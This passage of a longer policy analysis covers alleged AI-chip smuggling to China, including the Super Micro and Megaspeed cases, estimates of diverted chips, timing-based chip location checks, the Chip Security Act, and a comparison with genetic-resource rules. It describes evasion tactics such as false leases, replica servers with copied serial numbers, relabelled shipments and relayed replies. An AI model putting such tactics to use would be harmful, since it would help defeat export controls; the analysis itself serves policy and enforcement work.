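*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment, recounts that Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, held back shipments and began audits. One question was whether Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the machines, and the defendants allegedly helped produce false leases showing that it did. Prosecutors say the defendants stocked a rented warehouse with non-working replicas for an audit in August 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some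 of the same replicas, with the maker's labels and serial numbers, for the Commerce Department's own end-use check in December 2025.

The Justice Department credits an FBI investigation with exposing the scheme but does not explain in its announcement what prompted the investigation. Much of the evidence it describes came from outside the export papers. Security cameras filmed people preparing the replicas, and the defendants' encrypted messages covered how many servers to order and where in China to send them. It is still unclear whether the replicas fooled the Commerce inspectors. The inspection came about seven months after the $510 million of servers had gone, so spotting the replicas would not have stopped those shipments.

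Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw had pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and Super Micro is not a defendant. No jury has yet decided what Liaw knew or how much equipment reached China.

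### Chips exported as computer parts

In the Super Micro case, the export documents allegedly described the goods correctly but named the wrong user. In an earlier investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, the documents also misdescribed the goods. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a scheme that ran from October 2024 to May 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in October 2025. Hsu and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

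Federal agents arrested two more men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, shortly before the Justice Department announced the operation in December 2025. The charges against them were unproven at the time. Prosecutors say that people working with Gong bought chips through intermediaries, who claimed the chips were for American customers or for countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at US warehouses allegedly relabelled the chips under an invented brand, and the export papers described them as generic computer parts.

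Comparing the export declaration with the contents of the box should catch this. That check or something else seems to have worked at one point, because federal officers detained some of the equipment. Yuan allegedly joined discussions about what story would get it released. The officers could hold the equipment because it was still within reach of US law. A checkpoint that does only what the Nagoya Protocol requires could not have held it.

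The Justice Department also did not explain how investigators first learned of this scheme. It traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China that helped pay for Hsu's purchases, and agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

The $160 million probably overstates the value of the chips that arrived. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks computing power, cites the plea agreement for its count of 1,776 H100 chips that reached China through Hao Global. Other cases in the study imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, so those chips would be worth about $44 million. Failed shipments may explain part of the gap, and Hsu's prices may also have been higher.

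More guilty pleas have followed. In January 2026, a Chinese national living in southern California pleaded guilty to conspiracy in a case involving chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*).

### The missing chips at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026, came under suspicion because of a gap between its imports and its inventory. Epoch AI quotes press reporting that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors, some 50,000 fewer.

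A gap does not prove smuggling, because some chips could have been in transit, at sites that Nvidia's staff did not visit, or with a lawful buyer. Epoch AI therefore allows for anything from zero to 50,000 diverted chips in its calculations. Senator Elizabeth Warren has since cited reports that some of the chips turned up in a data-centre project in Shanghai. Megaspeed is under federal investigation and denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI thinks Megaspeed is a different company from Company-1 in the Super Micro indictment.

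This is the closest known case to what a chip registry would do. Someone compared a record of arrivals with an on-site count, and the two didn't match.

### What Nvidia has said

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In a June 2026 statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren contrasted his remark with the prosecutions. The alleged $510 million diversion took place in April and May 2025, around the time Huang spoke, and Hsu's exports also ran into May.

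Huang already knew of a US investigation into Megaspeed when he made his flat denial in May 2025. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he told senators on 3 December 2026 that he had learned of it in 2024. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. An investigation is not strictly evidence of diversion, but it makes the denial hard to defend.

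In March 2026 Warren and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the Commerce Secretary to examine whether Huang's denial had misled the officials who granted Nvidia licences to sell to China (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026).

By December 2026 Huang was wording his defense of Megaspeed more carefully. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares two written statements he made two days apart. He told House committees that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge", then told the Senate, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". The Senate statement describes only what Huang believed, not what happened to the chips.

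At the Senate hearing, Jensen Huang accepted that smuggling happens, saying that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He blamed a long supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies, with "sources of leakages" along the way (exchange printed in Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing*). When Warren accused him of lying, he answered "It was not a lie" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

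*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) gives Nvidia's current position. Huang believes that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and he says that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Both claims could be true however many chips reached China, since the first covers only Nvidia's own customers and what the company believed about them. Huang has also acknowledged an affair with Megaspeed's former head from late 2024 until about the end of 2025, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*, which is another reason to look for other evidence about Nvidia.

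### How many chips

The first careful estimate came from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although they call the data "patchy and likely unreliable" in their working paper (CNAS 2025). Several brokers might have advertised the same servers, or sellers might have advertised chips they hoped to find later.

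Grunewald and Fist combined this with press reports in a probabilistic model that multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Their median estimate is 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI gives the 90 per cent confidence range as 20,000 to 800,000. The weakest assumption is probably the number of chips per seller. Epoch AI mostly follows CNAS here and uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year, a nearly 60-fold difference.

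In April 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of the total, calculated in two ways. The first uses resale inside China, much like the CNAS model, but adds an allowance for chips that buyers arrange to import without a broker. The second starts from diversion outside China. Epoch AI listed the publicly alleged cases, discounted them because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered schemes.

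The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have detected about a quarter of all diversion, with a plausible range from 10 to 80 per cent. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, neither of which closely resembles moving servers across borders. If known cases accounted for 150,000 chips in China, the true total would be about 190,000 at an 80 per cent detection rate, 600,000 at 25 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence can't settle which rate is right.

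Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on the list of known cases, and no court has tested the claims about either at trial.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. Newer chips count for more, and a B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. Two estimates can be confused because their figures are similar but their units differ. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI estimates 466,000 actual chips.

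| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, chips | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, H100-equivalents | 2024–25 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, chips | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | 2024–25 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These figures support each other less than they seem to. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and modelled only 2025, and Epoch AI used the CNAS range for the number of sellers in its resale calculation. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000, in response to the Super Micro indictment, and the estimate could easily change again.

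Epoch AI's median estimate would make smuggled chips about a third of China's computing power, and even its lower bound is close to 300,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates exclude Chinese companies' use of chips that stay abroad.

### Which schemes come to light

The known cases are a biased sample. Both prosecutions involve goods that passed through the United States, where the FBI can seize equipment and question people. If a factory in Taiwan built a server for a reseller in Singapore, who quietly sent it on to Shenzhen, American investigators would have much less to find. Journalists' evidence is also biased, because they mostly meet brokers who want customers. Epoch AI notes that every known diversion case went through middlemen, but a company that smuggled for its own use would have no reason to advertise.

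Some large smuggling operations have apparently become public only through press reports. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told a House committee in 2025 that reporters at The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

Prosecuted cases probably contain too many false documents as well. Prosecutors have to show that a defendant knew about the violation, and a forged lease is good evidence of that. A data-centre owner who received servers lawfully, with accurate papers, and sold some of them a year later is harder to prosecute. The cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because they leave out the occasions when paperwork worked. If a smuggler gives up because of an awkward question about the end user, there is no crime to prosecute.

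### False papers and later investigations

A document check mostly tests whether documents are consistent. Company-1's end-user statements could agree with its leases because the same group was allegedly involved in both. When compliance staff asked whether the company had room for the servers, they allegedly received another false document. The fuller licence file that BIS now requires for H200 sales to China might well have been filled with false documents too.

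It helps to ask somebody outside the scheme. In the German case under the Nagoya Protocol, the user's papers failed only when officials in the provider country looked at them. For a data centre, officials could ask the landlord whether the lease was real, or the electricity company whether the building used enough power for the servers it was supposed to contain. Malaysian officials could ask both questions today, because neither requires access to a US licence.

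Inspections that check only labels have a similar problem. A register would allow random checks of serial numbers, but these work only if the inspector can tell a working chip from a replica. Allen cites a December 2024 report that smugglers had put duplicate serial numbers on other servers before inspections. The Commerce Department visited Company-1's warehouse a year after that report.

A chip registry alone would not have solved this, since an inspector would have found the registered serial numbers on the replicas. It would have been more useful in the Megaspeed case, where the number of chips was wrong. It could also have warned others about Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company 17 months before the US blacklisted it, but Huang first spoke publicly about Nvidia's concerns at the December 2026 hearing. The Protocol's communiqués are at least meant to be public, while Malaysian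 officials had no comparable source to check.

Records become more useful once investigators have a suspect. Epoch AI points out that detecting a scheme is easier than stopping a shipment, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals. Invoices and bank transfers let investigators trace payments back, as they did with Hsu. A false end-user statement ties a named person to a lie, and both Liaw and Sun faced a separate charge of conspiring to defraud the United States.

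The same applies to what sellers knew. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is demanding the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company. The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would also demand that Nvidia preserve its documents and correspondence (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

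But prosecution takes time. Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants ten months after the spring 2025 shipments. If Liaw's trial opens in March 2027, any servers that reached China that spring could have been running for nearly two years.

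## Tests and simulations of ways to locate a chip

The replicas allegedly prepared for the Super Micro inspections carried the maker's serial numbers, which anyone with a label printer can copy. A genuine AI chip also holds a secret key, a long number it uses to sign messages. A replica has no key, so it can't sign them. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, explains in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that Nvidia puts this key on the processor, where it is very hard to remove. If a smuggler moves the processor to another server, the key moves with it.

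A biological sample has no equivalent, because a barcode on a vial doesn't carry over to what a laboratory grows from it. DNA sequencing could show that two vials hold the same strain, but not who grew the second or when. The organism may also live wild on both sides of a border, so a company that has it may truthfully claim to have collected it in another country.

A chip can be in only one place, so proof that it was in Malaysia on Tuesday morning also proves it wasn't in Shenzhen then. Samples can be in several laboratories at once, so where the material is matters less than whether its holder has permission, and the Protocol's documents deal with permission.

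Chips also come from few makers, so one company's software update could reach most of the chips that matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this advantage is shrinking as manufacturing becomes less concentrated.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes how mobile networks can block stolen phones. Every phone sends a unique number when it joins a network, which compares the number with a list of stolen phones and can refuse the connection. This check can work well because a phone is nearly useless without a network. A diverted AI server works without one, so a location check on chips depends on owners who want to pass it.

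### How a timed reply limits distance

The method that most proposals favour measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It needs trusted servers at known addresses, which engineers call landmarks, and it works as follows:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The landmark checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which shows that this particular chip answered.
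4. The landmark converts the time between question and answer into a maximum distance.

The random number stops the owner from playing back an old reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal that returns after *t* milliseconds has travelled at most 200*t* km there and back, and the chip is at most 100*t* km away.

A chip that answers a Singapore landmark in 5 ms is therefore within 500 km of it. That circle includes Singapore, much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra, but no part of mainland China. A chip that replies in 30 ms could be up to 3,000 km away, possibly in southern China, but it could also be near the landmark on a slow connection.

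Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is a little over 1,900 km from Singapore (leaving aside the reefs that China occupies in the South China Sea). On the fibre rule, any reply in under 19 ms would rule out Hainan. A data centre that really is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, should pass easily. The round trip takes at least 3 ms, and even if winding cables and network equipment tripled that, the reply would arrive in 9 ms.

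The margin is much smaller near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 140 km from it, so a landmark there would need to receive the chip's reply within 1.4 ms. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign the message uses up 100 km of that distance. Physical inspections may remain the only practical check in such places. IAPS puts the precision of timing methods at about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the technique and the circumstances.

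A chip's owner can delay its replies but can't make them travel faster than light. If a small computer in Singapore forwards a landmark's question to a chip in Shenzhen, the trip to Shenzhen and back adds a delay that reveals the relay. If the owner delays the replies to every landmark, the area where the chip could be grows to cover most of the globe, which AI Frontiers describes as a warning sign in itself.

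IAPS worries about private cables, which carry signals faster than the congested public internet. These would fool a verifier that based its limits on ordinary internet speeds, but not one that assumed the full 200 km per millisecond. Radio links and some newer hollow fibres come close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, or 150 km per millisecond of round trip. A cautious verifier in Singapore would therefore lower its limit from 19 ms to about 12 ms. The Kuala Lumpur data centre would still pass, but with less room for delays from a bad connection.

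### Chips that don't answer

Someone who has smuggled chips into China has no reason to fake a reply if there is no penalty for not replying. They can block the landmark's messages and keep using the chips. The method therefore produces a list of chips with confirmed locations, and BIS has to decide what to conclude about the rest. BIS also needs a chip registry, or at least sellers' records, to know which chips should reply.

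Many silent chips would not have been diverted. Some would be in warehouses or repair shops, and others in secure data centres with no outside connection. Suppose exporters have sent a million chips abroad, smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them, and all of those are silent. If 5 per cent of the others also don't answer in a given month for ordinary reasons, BIS would have 69,000 silent chips, of which about two in seven were diverted. That is far better than the one in 50 it would find by choosing chips at random, but most of the alarms would still be false. Investigators would probably do better to look at buyers than at individual chips, because a customer whose 500 chips have never answered stands out.

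Avellar points out that timing gives little information during shipping and storage, before anybody switches the chip on. In the Super Micro case, a timing system could have raised an alarm only when the servers failed to come online. If the allegations are right, the servers were already in China by then. An alarm might still have prevented later orders.

Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. Trackers can follow goods in transit, a stage that timing misses, but a smuggler who unpacks the crate can look for them.

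An attacker might also try to steal the key. With it, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Petrie says that extracting the key would take highly specialised tools. If every chip has its own key, the attacker must repeat the work for each one. A software flaw could do more damage, because it might let someone forge replies from thousands of chips at once. IAPS thinks that combining timing with a registry would prevent most parties other than states from cheating on a large scale. However, some buyers of smuggled chips may have state backing.

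*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends a more modest standard, protection that reveals tampering, as in the inspection of nuclear material, because no chip can resist every attack. That would be enough for export control if BIS received the evidence before the buyer's next order.

### Tests so far

Researchers have been estimating the location of ordinary computers from reply times for two decades. Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, combined reply times from many landmarks, which are computers at known locations. Half of their estimates fell within 25 km of the true location in western Europe and within 100 km in the United States. Both regions had dense networks, and nobody was trying to deceive the system.

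*Dude, Where's That IP?* (Gill, Ganjali and colleagues, 2010) tested whether attackers could fool systems that locate internet addresses from network measurements. The attackers added delays, and the more precisely they tried to fake a location, the easier the attack was to detect. Methods that also used information about the route through the network did worse, because attackers had more inputs to manipulate. This supports using timing alone for chips, where officials mainly want to know whether a chip could be in China.

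Developers have also demonstrated the approach on an AI chip, Nvidia's H100, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. A demonstration can show that the chip produces a signed reply quickly enough, but enforcement depends more on how often honest data centres fail the test. Engineers could measure that in a trial at a few hundred sites with willing owners. The trial would also show how many chips are normally offline, the figure that mattered most in the example of the 69,000 silent chips.

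Nvidia has built its own location software. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the software estimates a chip's rough location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that it would come first to Blackwell chips. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the tool is called Fleet Intelligence and lets customers monitor their chips across data centres.

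Customers choose whether to install this software, so a smuggler can leave it out. It would help enforcement only if sellers required it and someone followed up when a chip stopped reporting. On 30 November 2026, days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced wider export-control programmes, as Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*.

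### The Georgetown comparison

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares timing with its alternatives. Feldgoise described the study to Tavenner. The researchers reviewed five categories of method, one of which, geolocation, has three main types:

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
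|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Somebody visits and checks the chips | Slow and expensive |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips away for checking | Not secure enough |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Inventory software | A program lists the chips an owner holds | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation by GPS | The chip reports a position from satellite signals | Easy to fake, and poor reception indoors |
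| Geolocation by network | The verifier infers a position from nearby networks | Relies on insecure infrastructure |
| Geolocation by timing | Landmarks measure the chip's replies | Coarse, and blind until the chip is running |

GPS is the most precise of these methods, often to within a few metres, but IAPS estimates that faking a signal can cost as little as $200. Export control needs much less precision, so a method that can distinguish Malaysia from China and is hard to fake is more useful than a more precise one that is easy to fake.

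The Georgetown researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate the cost of each of the two qualifying methods and how many diverted chips it should detect. In every scenario, timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did.

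The number of scenarios is less impressive than it sounds, because a simulation can vary many inputs at once. Ten inputs with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations. Running more of them can show that a result holds across the chosen range of inputs, but not that the range was right.

Suppose an agency has $2 million to check 500 data centres abroad, 20 of which have each sold off 500 chips. At $10,000 a visit, it can inspect 200 sites. If it picks them at random, it should find eight of the 20 that sold chips, and so 4,000 of the 10,000 missing chips. If the same money paid for timed checks at all 500 sites, those checks would find more chips as long as they detected more than 40 per cent of the missing ones.

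Good tips could change this. If informants and trade records led inspectors to 16 of the 20 sites, timing would have to detect more than 80 per cent to do better. The Georgetown team found no scenario in which inspections did better, so their inputs must have been more favourable to timing than this second case. Those inputs may well have been realistic. IAPS estimates that a simple timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, roughly the price of a few AI servers. But BIS would also have to pay to follow up false alarms, and a serious alarm usually leads to a site visit.

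The researchers would keep inspections. Feldgoise calls timing's limitations serious and sees physical visits as a useful supplement, particularly after an alarm. Avellar similarly suggests using timing first, then video or on-site checks when something looks wrong. Feldgoise expects the extra cost to deter some smugglers but thinks nobody can know how many.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House followed within days. According to CSIS, the original bill would have required high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

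Congress has since revised it heavily. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House's annual defence bill in June 2026, gives the Commerce Secretary a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names.

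The word "mechanism" is broader than it sounds. Companies could satisfy the requirement with:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- timed checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- other methods that the Secretary finds convincing

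The company statements seem aimed at large American cloud providers that run their own data centres abroad. The provider would have to certify that it has continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This leaves out resellers, whose statements were unreliable in the smuggling cases, but some chips could still meet the requirement without any independent check.

The timetable is slow. Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue final ones within a year. It would assess stronger mechanisms within two years, and could then take up to two more years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks could begin as late as December 2027, and stronger ones as late as the end of 2030.

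The requirement would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred. It would cover chips already abroad only if somebody lawfully moved them again, so the law would do little about the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably diverted.

Huizenga's text also lets Commerce record each chip's location and current user, and demand the information it needs for this from anyone in the supply chain. This would authorize the United States to create a chip registry but not require it to. The text does not give foreign governments access, so Malaysian officials might still have to ask Washington for a list.

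Several duties became weaker in the June text. The 2025 bill would have made exporters report evidence of diversion, whereas under the June text the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a check fails. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author says she has no legal experience, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 as requiring reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it to the extent consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations, which gives the department more control over its obligation. The Secretary could also waive requirements on grounds that include an undue burden on US competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

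Supporters have tried to pass the Act by attaching it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott approved the inclusion of three chip-export measures on 3 December 2026, the last approval they needed. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the negotiated text came out on 8 December and that the House could vote on it that week. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) names the Chip Security Act as one of the three measures. The Act was not yet law, and negotiators may have changed its details since June.

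### The dispute over tracking

Nvidia's public slogan against the idea is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Critics compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a US government plan from the 1990s that would have given officials a way into encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, replied in AI Frontiers that a timed check does not show what a customer is doing with the chip and gives only its rough location.

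CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page from a group campaigning for the bill, claims that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors. The June text is weaker. It provides that nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary" to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or anything that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. On its face, the text doesn't compel such features, but it also doesn't bar the Secretary from requiring them under some other power. A plain prohibition would answer Nvidia's objection better, and Congress could easily write one.

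Foreign customers may distrust the feature whatever the law provides. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and referred to American calls for tracking. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing also objected a year later, when US lawmakers moved to add the three measures to the defence bill. CSIS asks whether such controls would preserve global trust in American technology. That trust probably matters most among buyers in countries such as Malaysia, who can also consider Chinese chips.

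Supporters answer that checks could make sales easier. IAPS argues that verification would reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries. Huizenga's text partly adopts this idea by having Commerce recommend looser export rules for chips that have the mechanisms. Until Commerce offers looser rules, foreign buyers bear the inconvenience of the checks without any benefit.

Industry and its critics also disagree about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they never put it in writing. Both may be partly right. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, expects the software to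 take little work, but nobody has yet run it at scale against owners trying to evade it.

A chip that signs its own replies can answer from inside any server with a connection, so people don't have to follow the hardware. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale because chips sit inside servers, within complicated infrastructure, but this is a less serious problem when the chip itself replies. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the older method, in which companies had employees watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and a network aimed only at smuggling routes could be smaller. Data centres without an outside connection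 would need visits instead.

Other critics think the bill requires too little. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The alleged Super Micro replicas strengthen this objection. Commerce could fix the problem in the regulations by requiring audits at short notice and having each machine sign a message while the auditor watches.

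Tech Policy Press raises the harder problem of who controls and uses a chip. A processor in a Singapore server may be running cloud services for an American company, or it may belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Its replies to a landmark would look the same in both cases, and a company in Shenzhen could use it remotely every day without the chip failing a location check.

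## Use without possession: sequence data, rented computing and model access

A company in Shenzhen that rents a processor in Singapore can use the chip's computing power without possessing the chip itself. Biologists have similarly used organisms' genetic data for decades without handling the organisms. The Protocol's members have argued since 2016 about what users of such data owe.

### Working from the sequence

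Digital sequence information is genetic data, such as DNA sequences, that people can use without the physical sample. Laboratories deposit it in public databases such as GenBank, which the US government runs. Many records list the country where the organism was collected, but anybody can download a sequence without opening an account or saying who they are or why they want it.

Suppose the botanist with the mountain shrub publishes the genes that make the compound in its leaves. Many journals would require her to deposit the sequences. A cosmetics firm in Boston downloads them, orders synthetic copies of the genes and inserts them into yeast, which produces the compound. The firm has never handled the plant, so it hasn't asked for a permit and has no certificate to show. The provider country could have forbidden the botanist to publish the sequences in its contract with her, but it has no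 contract with the firm.

A firm in the EU would probably meet no checkpoint either, since European Commission guidance treats work on sequence data alone as outside the EU regulation. Working from sequence data is also fast. The biotechnology company Moderna finalized the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence and before it had a sample. Researchers later needed live virus to test the vaccine, so a control on samples can still catch some projects at that stage, though the firm brewing a face-cream ingredient may never need the shrub.

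Countries disagree about whether the Protocol covers sequence data, and its wording supports arguments on both sides. It defines a genetic resource as material, and many user countries conclude that a file in a database isn't one. Provider countries point to its definition of use as research and development on a resource's genetic or biochemical composition, which a sequence describes. Some countries have settled the question in their own law. Brazil's 2015 law covers information of genetic origin, so a company that works only from the sequence of a Brazilian plant still has to register.

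The obvious remedy was to attach a permit to each sequence, and many scientists opposed it. A routine search compares one new gene with many millions of stored sequences from around the world. If the search helps a company design an enzyme, nobody can say with much confidence which records contributed or how much each provider should get. Researchers also feared that permits would slow the free exchange of data they depend on during outbreaks.

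### A levy in place of tracing

The members took up sequence data in 2016, but two years later they could do little more than record their disagreement. In December 2022 they agreed to share the benefits of sequence data through a multilateral mechanism, a single arrangement that replaces separate contracts with each country. They settled most of its workings in Cali, Colombia, on 1 November 2024, and the Cali Fund began operating in February 2025.

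Contributions to the fund depend on a company's sector and size, so there is no need to track which sequences it has used. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) lists pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, biotechnology, and animal and plant breeding among the sectors. Under the 2024 decision, companies should contribute 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue if they exceed two of three limits, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.

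If the Boston firm has sales of $200 million and a profit of $30 million, its contribution would be $300,000 on the profit formula and $200,000 on the revenue formula. The two amounts are equal at a profit margin of 10 per cent, so a company above that margin would rather pay on revenue and one below it on profit. The firm's contribution would be the same whether it had used the shrub's genes or ten thousand others, so nobody has to trace which ones it used. The plant treaty's subscription avoids tracing in the same way.

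By 20 October 2026 the Cali Fund had collected $7,085. The British firms Prozomix and TierraViva AI had given $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM had given $1,085. Two others had pledged a further $3,571. The fund's designers had mentioned that it might raise a billion dollars a year.

Payment is voluntary, although the 2024 decision invites governments to adopt measures that encourage it. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris think tank, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet knew of no country that had, or was even discussing, legislation to reward contributors. Companies also want safeguards on how the fund spends their money.

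The pharmaceutical industry's international federation blames the mechanism's design. Its director of innovation policy, Guilherme Cintra, argues that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and rests on wrong assumptions about how companies use data to discover medicines. He may be right about medicines, but cosmetics firms and plant breeders have hardly paid either, which makes Landry's explanation more convincing.

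### The outcome in Yerevan

The fund's future was on the agenda at the Yerevan conference in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the draft decision submitted by the conference's president, reaffirmed the two rates and left most of the difficult questions for the 2028 meeting. It would set up a working group to develop the mechanism further, if money could be found. It also asked governments and others what "direct and indirect use" of sequence data means, and whether companies might pay according to particular products or services. Carbon Brief reports that countries signed off on all the major negotiating texts, so they probably adopted something close to this draft.

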